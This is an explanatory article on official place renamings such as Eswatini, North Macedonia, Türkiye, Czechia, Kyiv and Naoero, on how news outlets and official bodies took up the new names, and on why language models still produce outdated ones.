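# Official place renamings and outdated names in language models

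## What an official renaming is and how a model comes to know a name

An official renaming is a decision by a competent authority that a place has a new name, or that foreigners should spell the name differently or use a new short form. The superseded name stays in books, archives and web pages, and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) learn from that text. A model can therefore still produce the superseded name years later.

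*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), a paper on changing single facts inside a model, includes an example of a model using an older spelling of a place name. The researchers altered Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so that it gave Galician as the official language of the Soviet Union, and then had it continue writing about that country. After an alteration with one of the three methods they compared, the model gave the Soviet capital as Kiev, "which is the biggest city of the country". The capital was Moscow, and the alteration probably caused that mistake. The spelling may or may not be a second error. Most major American publications switched from Kiev to Kyiv in 2019, according to MultiLingual's *Why we say “Kyiv” and not “Kiev”*, but some careful writers would still use Kiev when writing about the Soviet period.

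### Four kinds of renaming

The simplest kind of official renaming gives a place a new name. King Mswati III announced on 19 April 2018 that Swaziland would be called the Kingdom of Eswatini from that day, as DW's *African king renames Swaziland as eSwatini* (2018) reported. Eswatini means "land of the Swazis" in Swati. The king then made the change law by a declaration under section 64(3) of the constitution. Africanews' *Swaziland name change to Eswatini is now official* (2018) quotes the text, which appeared in the official gazette as Legal Notice No. 80 of 2018.

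A name can also change by treaty. The Republic of Macedonia became North Macedonia in 2019 under the Prespa Agreement with Greece, which has a region called Macedonia and had long objected to its neighbour's use of the name. The agreement requires North Macedonia to use the new name at home as well as abroad.

Türkiye is different because the name did not change in Turkish. In *Why does Turkey want other Countries to start Spelling its Name ‘Türkiye’?*, the linguist Phillip Carter (2023) objects to news reports that the country changed its name, because Turks have used Türkiye since the 1920s and the government asked foreigners in 2022 to use it too. Carter compares this to Germany asking the world to write Deutschland, and contrasts it with Rhodesia becoming Zimbabwe. Kyiv is a similar case. The Ukrainian government kept the capital's name but asked for a romanization (a spelling in Latin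 letters) that follows the Ukrainian form instead of the Russian one, which gives Kiev.

The last kind of renaming adds a name without removing one. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Government approves request to enter the short country name “Česko”/”Czechia”* (2016), the Czech government decided on 2 May 2016 to have the short name entered in two United Nations databases, while the formal name stayed the same. The ministry said in *Short country name "Česko"/"Czechia" to be entered in UN databases* that people could keep using "Czech Republic" in all contexts and that no company needed to change its logo. It has since recommended the short name for international use, in *Which form of the country's name, “Czechia” or “the Czech Republic”*, but still describes both names as official. A model that writes "the Czech Republic" is therefore not making a mistake, as it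 would be if it gave "Swaziland" as a country's present name.

Renamings do not always fit one kind. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, announced in August 2026 that it was now Naoero. The Los Angeles Times' *A nation renamed stands up at the U.N* (2026) reported that its president, David Adeang, told the UN General Assembly in September that Nauru was only how the name had sounded to outsiders. That makes the change look like Türkiye's request, but Naoero is also changing its international code from NRU to NRO and the word for its people from Nauruan to dei-Naoero, which goes further than asking for a different spelling.

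### Endonyms and exonyms

The UN Group of Experts on Geographical Names' *Glossary of Terms for the Standardization of Geographical Names* (2007) defines an endonym as a place's name in an official or well-established language of the area where the place lies. An exonym is a name in a language spoken mainly elsewhere that differs in form from the local name. Warsaw is the English exonym for Warszawa, and Londres is the French one for London. An endonym remains an endonym when it is only converted to another alphabet. In the glossary, Moskva and Beijing are endonyms in Latin letters, while Peking is an exonym. By the same reasoning, Kyiv is the Ukrainian endonym in Latin letters.

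Not every renaming replaces an exonym with an endonym. English is an official language of Eswatini, so by the UN definition Swaziland was an endonym until 2018. Some exonyms also aren't under pressure to change. The UN recommends using as few exonyms as possible internationally, but English speakers still say Greece rather than Elláda, and the Greek government has not campaigned against it.

Some exonyms have official standing. Leo Dillon (2002), in *Recent discussions in the United States Board on Geographic Names*, a paper for a UN conference, explains that the board approves certain "conventional names", such as the Danube, in place of local official ones because English has used them for so long. The board tries to keep such names few, but Dillon reports that many government employees made up their own anglicized forms because their readers could not be expected to know, for example,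 that Pulau Bangka is an island.

### Who decides, and for whom

A national government decides which name its own institutions use, but it can only ask other countries and international organizations to adopt it. It usually makes that request to the United Nations, which mostly records what its members tell it. When Türkiye's letter arrived in June 2022, a UN spokesman said that the change took effect "from the moment" the secretariat received it, and that such requests were not uncommon, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2022). The UN Digital Library's *TÜRKİYE* entry dates the change to 26 May, a few days before the letter arrived. The new name then goes into UNTERM, the terminology database that UN staff use for official documents.

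The UN's geographical-names experts cover a wider range of places but have less power. They publish definitions and recommendations for all kinds of places, including cities and rivers. The UN also once planned a single gazetteer, or index of place names, for the whole world. *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) reports that it never appeared because countries could not settle their differences.

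The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the two- and three-letter country codes used in web addresses and passports. The standard behind them, ISO 3166, takes its country names from UN sources, as ISO's *The International Standard for country codes and codes for their subdivisions* explains, although people often treat the codes as the final authority on names. Name changes therefore take time to reach the standard. On 6 June 2022, a contributor signing as kim (2022) wrote to a mailing list about computer time zones that UNTERM already had Türkiye while ISO was still evaluating the request. Another contributor had just pointed out that the UN's own statistical list still had Turkey. For some weeks, programmers could find different names for the country in different official lists.

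The U.S. Board on Geographic Names standardizes place names for the federal government, including the names of foreign places. Its decisions apply only to the federal government, and its fact sheet *Getting the Facts Straight* lists the idea that they apply to everyone in the country among common misconceptions. Federal departments do not necessarily adopt a new name when the UN does. Carter notes that the State Department did not agree to write Türkiye until January 2023.

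Press style guides probably do more than any of these bodies to shape the English that people read, though formally they bind only the publications that adopt them. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, adopted Kyiv in August 2019. It gave a reason specific to Ukraine, that many Ukrainians associate the name Kiev with Russian and Soviet rule, and it kept the English names Rome, Moscow and Warsaw. It also kept the old spelling for chicken Kiev and for Kievan Rus, the medieval state. But AP still called Türkiye "Turkey" in a report on Naoero that the Los Angeles Times carried in September 2026, more than four years after the UN adopted the new name. The report mentioned "Turkiye", without the umlaut, as the country's official name.

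None of these authorities can dictate what ordinary English speakers write. Dillon observed that people resist attempts to replace a familiar exonym with an unfamiliar official name, and that Americans tend to drop diacritics (marks such as the two dots in ü). A language model learns from both official documents and everyday writing, and the official documents are a small part of the total.

### How a model learns and uses names

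A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable in that context. A model produces "Kyiv" because the name appeared often enough after similar words in the training text, not because someone entered it in a list of places.

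A name may be one token or several, depending on the model. If it is several, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given everything before it:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{context}) = P(t_1 \mid \text{context}) \times P(t_2 \mid \text{context}, t_1) \times \dots$$

To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

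Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training text holds little or nothing. Training text that ends in 2025 may include "Naoero" as the islanders' own word for their country, but not as its official name in English. Stated cutoffs are only approximate. In January 2023 ChatGPT gave its cutoff as 2021, but Semafor's *ChatGPT knows Elon Musk is Twitter’s CEO* reported that it could say that Queen Elizabeth II had died and Charles had succeeded her, which happened in September 2022. It still called the new king Prince Charles and gave Jair Bolsonaro, who lost the 2022 election, as president of Brazil. The date that a model's knowledge actually matches (its effective cutoff) can therefore differ between subjects, and a model can include news of an event but still use the older name for the person or place.

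After pretraining, developers train the model further on sample answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage, called post-training, turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it can also change which names the model tends to use. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a study of outdated answers, used models that had not been post-trained, because post-training makes it harder to see what a model learned in pretraining.

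System prompts and retrieval also influence which name a model writes, but they act only while someone is using it and don't change its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation, and might include "write Türkiye, not Turkey". Retrieval means searching for documents when the user asks a question and giving them to the model with the question. If the documents use the new name, the model is more likely to use it too, but old articles can make the old name more likely.

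### Why a model has no single entry for a place

As Wijegunarathna and colleagues describe, a digital gazetteer keeps a record for each place, with a name, a location, a type such as "river" or "town", and often some alternative names. When a country changes its name, an editor changes one field, and every later lookup returns the new name. A language model instead has weights that yield a probability for each possible name in each context, with no single field that holds a place's name. The old and new names are simply different strings of tokens.

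Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described a general effect of this kind in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one. The paper focused on multiple-choice tests, where a model can score badly because it has spread its probability over correct wordings that are not among the options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) groups each answer with its synonyms and describes how a wrong answer can score higher than the right one even when the right answer's group has more total probability.

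When a place's new name has more than one spelling, the old name can be the most likely string even if the new name is more likely overall. If a model gives "Turkey" a probability of 0.4 in some sentence, "Türkiye" 0.3 and "Turkiye" 0.3 (the figures are invented), the new name's two spellings total 0.6, but a model that always chose the most likely string would write "Turkey" every time. A model that chose at random in proportion to the probabilities would write "Turkey" in about four answers out of ten, so the same question could get different names on different occasions. Either way, it is clear which country is meant. New names may be especially prone to this because their spelling is often unsettled at first. In 2018, for example, the Swazi gazette used "Eswatini" while DW used "eSwatini".

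These probabilities depend on the surrounding words. A good model should make "Kiev" very likely after "chicken", consistent with AP style, but unlikely in a sentence about a recent summit. Correcting a name in a model is therefore harder than correcting it in a gazetteer, because the new name has to become more likely in many contexts while the old one has to remain likely in some of them.

A date is one of the stronger contextual cues. Hossain and colleagues define a conflict in which the model assigns more probability to the outdated answer when the question stands alone, but far more to the newer answer when the question begins with something like "As of 2024". The weights hold both answers, and the wording of the question determines which one the model gives. Their test questions were about office holders, such as heads of state and chief executives, so they bear on place names only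 by analogy. A model's default name for a place is the one it gives when the prompt supplies neither a name nor a date. A newer name that the model gives only with suitable prompting is a dispreferred name, as distinct from a name it never learned.

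## How the spelling Kyiv spread through English and other languages

A model can learn only the spellings people had used by the time its developer collected the training text. The main English-language publishers switched to Kyiv on known dates, most of them between February 2019 and September 2020. Many publishers in other languages changed their spelling only after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and some still haven't. If an English-language model's training text ended in 2018, the city's name would have been spelled Kiev almost everywhere in it, usually by writers who were correctly following their style guides.

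### Official spellings before 2018

In October 1995, four years after independence, the Ukrainian government adopted rules for writing place names in Latin letters in laws and official documents. Under those rules, Київ becomes Kyiv. The U.S. Board on Geographic Names accepted Kyiv as one of its standard forms in 2006, according to *The Pronunciation of the Capital of Ukraine in English-Speaking Media* (Bikelienė, 2023). The Ukrainian cabinet issued a national romanization system in 2010, and in 2012 a UN conference on geographical names recommended it for Ukrainian place names.

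In December 2017 the major English-language outlets still almost always wrote Kiev, except in names such as the *Kyiv Post*, and Kiev was the BBC's house style. Nearly all the large outlets whose switch has a known date made it in 2019 or later. NHPR's radio report *Kyiv or Kiev?* (2022) dates the change earlier, to the years after Russia sent troops into Crimea in 2014, and some outlets may well have switched then.

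Writers who wanted to follow the Ukrainian form had several spellings to choose from. The romanization system that the American and British governments had used since 1965 gave Kyyiv, library catalogues used Kyïv, and linguists used Kyjiv.

### The #KyivNotKiev campaign

On 2 October 2018 the Ukrainian foreign ministry and StratCom Ukraine, an organization that works on government communication, launched the online campaign #KyivNotKiev. The ministry's public diplomacy department runs it as part of a wider campaign, CorrectUA. CorrectUA also promotes Odesa over Odessa, Kharkiv over Kharkov and Lviv over Lvov, and asks people to stop writing "the Ukraine".

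The campaign opened with a two-week "marathon". Every day or two the ministry named a foreign news outlet, and Ukrainians on social media asked it to write Kyiv. The ten targets were Reuters, the BBC, CNN, Euronews, Al Jazeera, the Guardian, the Daily Mail, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Thousands of people took part, including the health minister, and more than 10 million social media users saw the hashtag. Critics called the campaign populist and a distraction from more serious problems.

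The organizers then turned to airports, which used Kiev almost exclusively. According to The World (2019), an American radio programme, they planned to start with the world's ten busiest airports. Most airports had refused to change because the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, listed the city as Kiev. Brussels Airport switched anyway in April 2019, and by January 2020 the campaign counted 63 airports and three airlines that had switched.

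On 11 June 2019 the U.S. Board on Geographic Names dropped Kiev as a conventional name, which left Kyiv as the only name for use within the federal government. The board acted on the State Department's recommendation, according to the language blog Grammarphobia (2022). Two days later the Ukrainian embassy in Washington announced the decision and said it would affect flight listings around the world, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. IATA switched to Kyiv in October 2019, following the board's decision.

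The U.S. Board on Geographic Names' *Geographic Names Standardization Policy for Ukraine* (2021) gives only Kyiv for the capital, but it still lists conventional English names for other places, such as Dnieper and Crimea. It also lists "Ukraine" as a conventional name, because the approved local form is Ukraina.

### When English-language publishers switched

The World's newsroom adopted Kyiv early in 2019. The Guardian and its sister paper, the Observer, followed on 13 February and kept the old spelling only for chicken Kiev, according to LB.ua's *The Guardian updates style guide to change Kiev to Kyiv* (2019).

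The Associated Press announced its change on 14 August 2019. Another news organisation had switched at least six months earlier, although Grammarphobia and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, both treat AP as the first. AP's decision probably put the new spelling into more text than the Guardian's did, because newspapers and websites around the world reprint AP's reports. AP said the new style covered "text, captions and datelines". A dateline is the place name at the head of a report, so every AP story filed from the city would now begin with the new spelling.

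AP still allowed the old spelling in some contexts, including historical ones, and gave chicken Kiev and Kievan Rus as examples. It set no cutoff date for historical contexts, so an editor would have to decide whether, for instance, a report on the city in the Second World War should say Kiev. AP stories written after August 2019 can therefore contain either spelling and still follow the style guide. The new spelling has since spread to the dish, which the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's began selling as chicken Kyiv in 2022.

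By late October 2019, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the Telegraph and the BBC had followed AP in adopting "Kyiv", according to the Atlantic Council. The Economist switched at the end of that month and the New York Times in November. Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, waited until January 2022. NPR, the American public radio network, changed its pronunciation that same month, although some of its presenters had already done so on their own.

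The campaign probably helped, since at least five of its ten targets switched within fourteen months, after more than two decades in which official requests had achieved little. But it is hard to tell how much of the change it caused. AP, which was not one of the ten, cited the Ukrainian government's preference and the growing use of Kyiv by governments and other media, as well as the old name's Soviet associations. Most of the switches also came shortly after the American board's decision. The board has no authority over the press, but Vice News mentioned the decision when it explained its own change, according to a list of style changes compiled by Wikipedia editors. Ukraine was also unusually prominent in American news in autumn 2019 because of the impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which gave editors a practical reason to settle the question.

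English Wikipedia renamed its article on the city on 16 September 2020. This was the thirteenth attempt, in the article's nineteenth year, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The editor who closed the discussion found a "rough consensus" for Kyiv based on usage in reliable English-language sources, in a summary that Deckers (2020) quoted on the time-zone mailing list. Wikipedia therefore followed the newspapers, about a year later. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so the date of the renaming matters more than most, but the decision covered only one article's title and did not by itself change the spelling in every other article that mentions the city.

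Some reference works were even slower to adopt Kyiv. Bikelienė found that the online Longman dictionary for learners of English still gave Kiev as the capital of Ukraine in April 2023.

### What the usage figures show

The people who work on the time zone database, which computers and phones use to work out local time, argued about the spelling for years because the database names its zones after cities. Their rule was to follow common English usage rather than the official spelling, so they kept trying to measure that usage. On 15 August 2020 the database's maintainer, Paul Eggert, searched Google and got about 48 million web results for Kyiv and 108 million for Kiev. Google News gave 4.1 million and 9.4 million, so Kyiv's share was about 30 per cent in both.

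Wollman (2020), in *Change Request*, answered with data from Google's scanned books, which he thought more reliable because books are edited. When he excluded "chicken Kiev", Kyiv was gaining on Kiev but had not overtaken it by 2019, the last year in the data. The gap was similar to those between Mumbai and Bombay and between Kolkata and Calcutta, whereas Beijing had passed Peking by about 1980. Wollman's graph averaged each year with up to three years on either side, so its last point covered 2016 to 2019 and would barely show the newspapers' switch. Atwood (2022), in *Wrong name of timezone*, found in the same kind of data from 1990 onwards that Kiev fell sharply while Kyiv rose steadily.

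The web counts are much rougher because Google's totals are only estimates. In November 2020 Deckers reported 135 million results for Kiev and 48 million for Kyiv, which would mean that Kyiv's share had fallen to 26 per cent in three months. A real fall is unlikely so soon after Wikipedia's change. A search from Britain in mid-March 2022 gave 98 million for Kyiv and 97 million for Kiev. Even if the exact figures mean little, a rise in Kyiv's share from under a third to about half fits the other evidence.

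These counts also mix old pages with new ones. By March 2022 most large English-language outlets were writing Kyiv in new stories, but the web as a whole was still evenly split between the two spellings because it held decades of earlier text. A model trained on a broad collection of web pages learns from both the old text and the new.

Bikelienė's study covers 307 recordings from English-language broadcasters and online channels. It compares each speaker's pronunciation of the name with its spelling in the accompanying text, and separates usage by date.

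| Period | Recordings | Kyiv in writing | Kyiv in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 23 February 2022 | 72 | 25.4% | 9.7% |
| 24 February to April 2022 | 83 | 63.9% | 56.6% |
| May to November 2022 | 77 | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| January to April 2023 | 75 | 76% | 78.7% |

(The paper prints "Kiev" beside the 76 per cent, apparently by mistake, since the next sentence describes a successful move to the Ukrainian form.)

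The shift from Kiev to Kyiv in speech at the start of the war was far too large to be chance, while the smaller rises afterwards were not statistically significant. Between 24 and 28 February speakers still said Kiev 1.7 times as often as Kyiv, but in March they said Kyiv about twice as often as Kiev. Before the war, writing was well ahead of speech. In thirteen recordings the speaker said Kiev while the text had Kyiv, and the reverse happened once. Bikelienė notes that language change usually spreads from speech to writing. Writing probably led in this case because an editor can change a publication's spelling in a day, while presenters have to change a habit.

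The written figures probably overstate the invasion's effect. The first row combines eight years, during which many large outlets changed their style, so Kyiv's share just before the invasion was probably well above 25 per cent. The study also counts automatic subtitles as writing, and speech-recognition software often got the name wrong. It kept producing Kiev when people said Kyiv, and sometimes produced "cave", "keep" or "key for". The study is therefore a better guide to video transcripts than to newspapers.

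The war also greatly increased the amount of text about the city, and some of it still used the old spelling. The GDELT Project's *How Is The Capital Of Ukraine Spelled On Television News* (2022) counted mentions of Kiev on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News over ten years and found surges in spring 2014, in autumn 2019 and from December 2021. The old spelling could therefore appear more often even while its share of mentions was falling.

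The time zone maintainers changed their minds in April 2022. Leskiv (2022), in *Change Request*, asked them to rename the zone Europe/Kiev to Europe/Kyiv. A contributor who had earlier sided with Kiev now agreed, saying that it was hard to find English-language media that did not use Kyiv. Eggert made the change within two days. It reached users in August, when Eggert (2022), in *2022b release of tz code and data available*, explained that Kyiv "is more common in English now". Several contributors wanted Europe/Kiev to keep working as an alias so that older software would not break, but the alias has also given programmers less reason to remove the old name from their code.

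Eggert did not rename Europe/Uzhgorod and Europe/Zaporozhye because he saw less agreement in English on how to spell those cities. He had been writing "Zaporizhia" in the database's comments since 2007, and was not sure that the official Zaporizhzhia was the right English form. This suggests that CorrectUA has had less success with smaller cities than with the capital, and that a model that reliably writes Kyiv may still use Russian-based spellings for other places in Ukraine.

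### Other languages

In most other languages the change began with the invasion, about three years after English. The main dates for Dutch, German, Korean and Japanese are these:

| Date | Language | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Dutch | de Volkskrant | Kiev to Kyiv, the first newspaper in the Netherlands to switch |
| 2 March 2022 | Korean | South Korean foreign ministry | Kiyepeu to Kiiu |
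| 31 March 2022 | Japanese | Japanese foreign ministry | Kiefu to Kīu |
| April 2022 | German | Austrian foreign ministry | Kiew to Kyjiw |
| 8 July 2022 | Dutch | Dutch Language Union | Kyiv listed alongside Kiev |
| 13 October 2022 | Dutch | De Groene Amsterdammer | Kiev to Kyiv |
| 20–22 February 2023 | Dutch | NOS (public broadcaster) and NRC | Kiev to Kyiv |
| 24 February 2024 | German | German foreign ministry | Kiew to Kyjiw |
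| 30 October 2024 | German | Der Spiegel and Die Zeit | Kiew to Kyjiw |
| 23 February 2025 | German | Der Standard (Austria) | Kiew to Kyjiw |

Dutch outlets disagreed for about two years over whether to write Kiev or Kyiv. De Volkskrant chose Kyiv, citing its readers, the English-language press and the Dutch foreign ministry, and pointed out that it already wrote Lviv instead of the Russian-based Lvov. RTL Nieuws, a commercial broadcaster, kept Kiev as "the most neutral and Dutch name for the city", a reason that The Low Countries, a magazine about Dutch and Flemish culture, called nonsense. NOS at first kept Kiev, following the Dutch Language Union, the intergovernmental body that sets Dutch spelling. It switched to Kyiv a year into the war because Dutch usage had shifted. The newspaper Trouw adopted most Ukrainian spellings in January 2023 but kept Kiev, an exception it had quietly dropped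 by early 2024.

The Language Union adds a new form once people commonly use it, but removes an old one only when it has fallen out of use. For now, both spellings of the city's name are on the official list, so Dutch writers can use either.

In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the change is less complete. The public broadcaster VRT decided in February 2022 to keep Kiev, arguing that it was an established Dutch name and not simply the Russian one. The newspaper De Standaard switched to the spellings Charkiv and Volodymyr Zelensky in the summer of 2024 but kept Kiev and Odessa. As of March 2026, Het Laatste Nieuws, De Morgen, Het Nieuwsblad and Het Belang van Limburg had no apparent policy and used both spellings, sometimes in the same article, though Kiev was still more common. Kyiv tended to appear when a story cited an organization with the word in its name, such as the Kyiv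 Independent. The Flemish government's language advice service still preferred Kiev.

The new German spelling is Kyjiw, not Kyiv. The German news agencies had agreed in 2014 to keep Kiew, and some outlets began to use Kyjiw in the first weeks of the invasion. The foreign ministry changed the spelling in the official directory of country names that government agencies follow, but the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Die Welt, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Swiss Neue Zürcher Zeitung were still printing Kiew at the turn of 2026. The dictionary publisher Duden accepts Kiew, Kyjiw, Kyiv and Kyïv. A German-language model that writes Kiew therefore spells the name as several of the main newspapers do, while an English-language model that writes Kiev about current events differs from nearly all the main English-language newspapers.

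Ukraine's embassy in Tokyo had asked for the Japanese change in 2019, almost three years before the government agreed to it at the end of March 2022. In the first weeks of the war, a reader had complained to Language Log, a linguistics blog, that no Japanese news outlet he knew of had dropped the Russian-based form. Kyiv and Kiev are written with the same two characters in Chinese, so there was little reason to change the capital's name, although the forms for some other Ukrainian cities did change in 2022. Polish and Finnish have long-established names of their own, Kijów and Kiova.

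Changing a style guide also does not change articles already published. When the Amsterdam newspaper Het Parool switched to Kyiv in March 2023, it said it would not change the spelling in its earlier online articles. Text collected from its website now will therefore mostly use Kiev in articles from before that month and mostly Kyiv in later ones.

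## How Türkiye, North Macedonia, Eswatini, Czechia and Naoero were taken up

Most large English-language news outlets had settled on Kyiv by the end of 2020, but they have accepted some new country names more readily than others. In January 2023, seven months after the UN adopted Türkiye, the journalist Jon Allsop looked for a major English-language outlet that had also adopted it and found none. In his Columbia Journalism Review newsletter, *The State Department says ‘Turkey’ is ‘Türkiye’ now* (2023), he wrote that North Macedonia and Eswatini had both quickly become normal in the American press.

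### Türkiye

The Turkish government started by instructing its own officials to write Türkiye instead of Turkey, Turquie and other foreign forms, especially in dealings with other states and international organizations. The instruction came in presidential memorandum 2021/24, published in the official gazette on 4 December 2021, which also called for exports to be labelled "Made in Türkiye". The linguist Ali Fuad Selvi (2025) notes in *Nation Rebranding in Turkey* that the memorandum's title described the name as a brand. In February 2022 the government sent public bodies a guide to replacing "Turkey" on their websites and social media accounts.

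Selvi found that even the national airline still operated as Turkish Airlines in 2025. In June 2022 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had announced that its planes would carry the name Türkiye Hava Yolları instead, then changed this to Türk Hava Yolları.

NATO adopted the name Türkiye alongside the UN in June 2022, according to AP's *With ethnic and historical considerations, rebranding nations is harder than renaming products* (September 2026). Turkey had asked for the change in all languages, but the UN Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use* lists the country as Türkiye in English and still as Turtsiya in Russian and Tu'erqi in Chinese. A model that uses those names in Russian and Chinese therefore matches UN practice.

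The U.S. State Department announced on 5 January 2023 that it would write Türkiye in "most formal, diplomatic, and bilateral contexts". The U.S. Board on Geographic Names had approved the new name at the Turkish embassy's request. It also kept "Turkey" and "Republic of Turkey" as conventional names, so federal employees can still use them. The department's spokesman said the board kept them because the American public understood them more widely. In 2019, the board had dropped Kiev altogether in favor of Kyiv, so federal employees can no longer write Kiev.

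Allsop asked several American newsrooms what they planned to do. The Washington Post was keeping Turkey because its style guide calls for country names in English and the two names were "synonymous". CNN said it weighs a country's request against how well its audience understands the existing name, and that Turkey served that audience best "for now". AP, Reuters and BuzzFeed News had not decided. BuzzFeed's copy chief said her desk also considers what a place calls itself and whether the older name is colonial.

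The Post's reason does not fully explain its choices. Kiev and Kyiv are synonymous too, yet the Post had switched to Kyiv in 2019. One difference is that many Ukrainians associate Kiev with Russian rule, while Turkey is simply the English name. The politics of the two requests also differed. Allsop was reluctant to go along with what he saw as an election-year publicity campaign by Erdoğan, whose government jails many journalists. Erdağ Göknar, a scholar of Turkey at Duke University, told him that keeping the old name would do little for liberal democracy there either. The newsrooms said very little about politics, so it is hard to know how much it influenced them.

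A magazine copy editor also told Allsop that copy editors like to see whether a new name has caught on before recommending it. Newspapers are one of the main ways a name catches on, so this caution can keep the old name in use for years.

The ü is also an obstacle because standard English keyboards lack it. Selvi describes writers typing Turkiye instead, which leaves three spellings in circulation and complicates web searches. The words Turk and Turkish have not changed, so writers who adopt the new name still have to combine it with the old adjective.

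AP said in September 2026 that it keeps Turkey because the spelling is common in English and familiar to readers worldwide, and that it reviews the decision regularly. It said the U.S. government mostly uses Türkiye, but found a British government travel warning that used Turkey. More people have probably seen the new name through sport than through diplomacy. When the United States played Türkiye at the World Cup on 25 June 2026, Mental Floss (2026), an American general-interest site, published an explanation for readers who knew the country as Turkey. It reported that the State Department and the UN both list the country on their websites as "Turkey (Türkiye)". The UN's statistical list, however, has only Türkiye.

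Selvi concludes that the new name's influence is limited to the formal communications of Turkish officials and organizations. This is roughly right about ordinary English, but too strong overall, because many foreign governments and international bodies now use the name. AP uses "Turkey" and the UN uses "Türkiye", so a model that defaults to either name matches one of them.

### North Macedonia

North Macedonia already had two names in English before the change. Because of Greece's objections, the UN admitted it in 1993 as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", while its constitutional name was the Republic of Macedonia. The two countries' foreign ministers signed the Prespa Agreement on 17 June 2018. The parliament in Skopje amended the constitution in January 2019, the Greek parliament ratified the agreement two weeks later, and it entered into force on 12 February 2019.

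The agreement covers much more than the country's name:

- The state is the Republic of North Macedonia, or North Macedonia for short.
- The official language is "Macedonian", without "North".
- A citizen's nationality is "Macedonian/citizen of the Republic of North Macedonia".
- State bodies are "of North Macedonia", as in "the government of North Macedonia".
- "Macedonian" can still describe many things that have no connection with the state, such as private companies.
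- The country codes MK and MKD stay the same, except on vehicle number plates.

Greeks also still use "Macedonia" and "Macedonian" for their northern region and its ancient history. A program that changed every "Macedonia" to "North Macedonia" would therefore introduce errors, and so would one that wrote "the North Macedonian language". "The Macedonian government" is common in English but doesn't follow the agreement.

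Sources disagree on how widely the name North Macedonia has been adopted. Allsop, in CJR, reports that American media accepted it quickly and widely, while Selvi cites it as a name that has not been widely adopted. Allsop is the better guide to written English because he compares newsroom practice, whereas Selvi mentions the country only in passing and gives no usage figures. Selvi may be more accurate about how people talk. The short form Macedonia is still in political use inside the country. President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova used it when she took her oath in May 2024, and the Greek ambassador walked out.

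Official lists can also use a new name for events that predate it. A membership list from the United Nations (2022) dates North Macedonia's admission to 8 April 1993, almost 26 years before the country had that name. A numbered note accompanies the entry, but a reader or a program that takes only the name and the date would miss it. Statistics Canada's list of country names and codes since 1970 instead gives each one a start date, and an end date if it is no longer current.

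### Eswatini

Eswatini's change was the simplest of the five. The king declared the new name in April 2018, without a referendum or a treaty. The name has no diacritics, and no other country objected to it. AP judged in 2026 that it had "largely taken root in just a few years".

CJR observed in 2023 that American reports still often followed Eswatini with a phrase such as "the country formerly known as Swaziland". This helps readers, and it also gives a language model good evidence that the two names refer to the same country and which one is older, even if most of the model's training text about the country predates 2018.

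Traces of the name Swaziland remain in official use. The country's three-letter code is still SWZ. The UN Statistics Division uses forms of Eswatini in its French and Russian lists, but its Chinese list still has Siweishilan, which imitates the sound of "Swaziland". A Chinese-language model that produces the older form is therefore consistent with the UN's Chinese list.

### Czechia

The Czech government added the short name Czechia in 2016 and kept Czech Republic as the long form, so foreigners had little to change. Selvi lists this among changes as "from Czech Republic to Czechia", which makes it sound like a replacement. The two names work much like France and the French Republic, except that English speakers had become used to the long form.

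The UN Statistics Division uses Czechia because it lists the short names that the UN uses in daily work, which can differ from those in formal documents. AP's stylebook accepts both Czechia and the Czech Republic, and has advised writers who choose Czechia to explain that the country is better known in English by the longer name. The national football and ice hockey teams began competing internationally as Czechia around 2022.

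Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, said in 2020 that he did not like the name "Czechia" at all. Since "Czech Republic" is also correct, writers have had less reason to change than they had with Swaziland, and no one needs to correct older articles. Writers can also often avoid the choice, because the adjective "Czech" goes with either name.

### Naoero

President David Adeang introduced a constitutional amendment in parliament on 29 January 2026. PINA (2026), a Pacific news agency, reported that it would replace "Nauru" with "Naoero" throughout the constitution, and that courts and officials would read "Nauru" in any other law as "Naoero". Parliament would therefore not have to remove "Nauru" from its other laws.

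The amendment then had to wait 90 days. On 12 May all 16 members present voted for it, according to PINA, and the speaker certified it the next day. At the time, news outlets including the German broadcaster DW reported that the country would next hold a referendum (Vaid, 2026, *Nauru moves to change its name in break from colonial past*).

Nauru's government notified the UN of the country's new name, Naoero, on 26 June and announced the change publicly in the last days of July. RNZ's *Nauru officially changes name to Naoero* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that Naoero was "not a new name seeking acceptance by the people", since islanders already used it and it was on the coat of arms. AP's *A nation renamed stands up at the UN* (2026) puts the announcement in August, a few days after the government's statement.

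On 3 August, *Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, said it was not immediately clear whether the constitution had been formally amended. According to PINA, the government said the speaker's certification on 13 May enacted the change. That seems to settle which name the government considers legally valid, though some readers may still wonder why it first promised a referendum.

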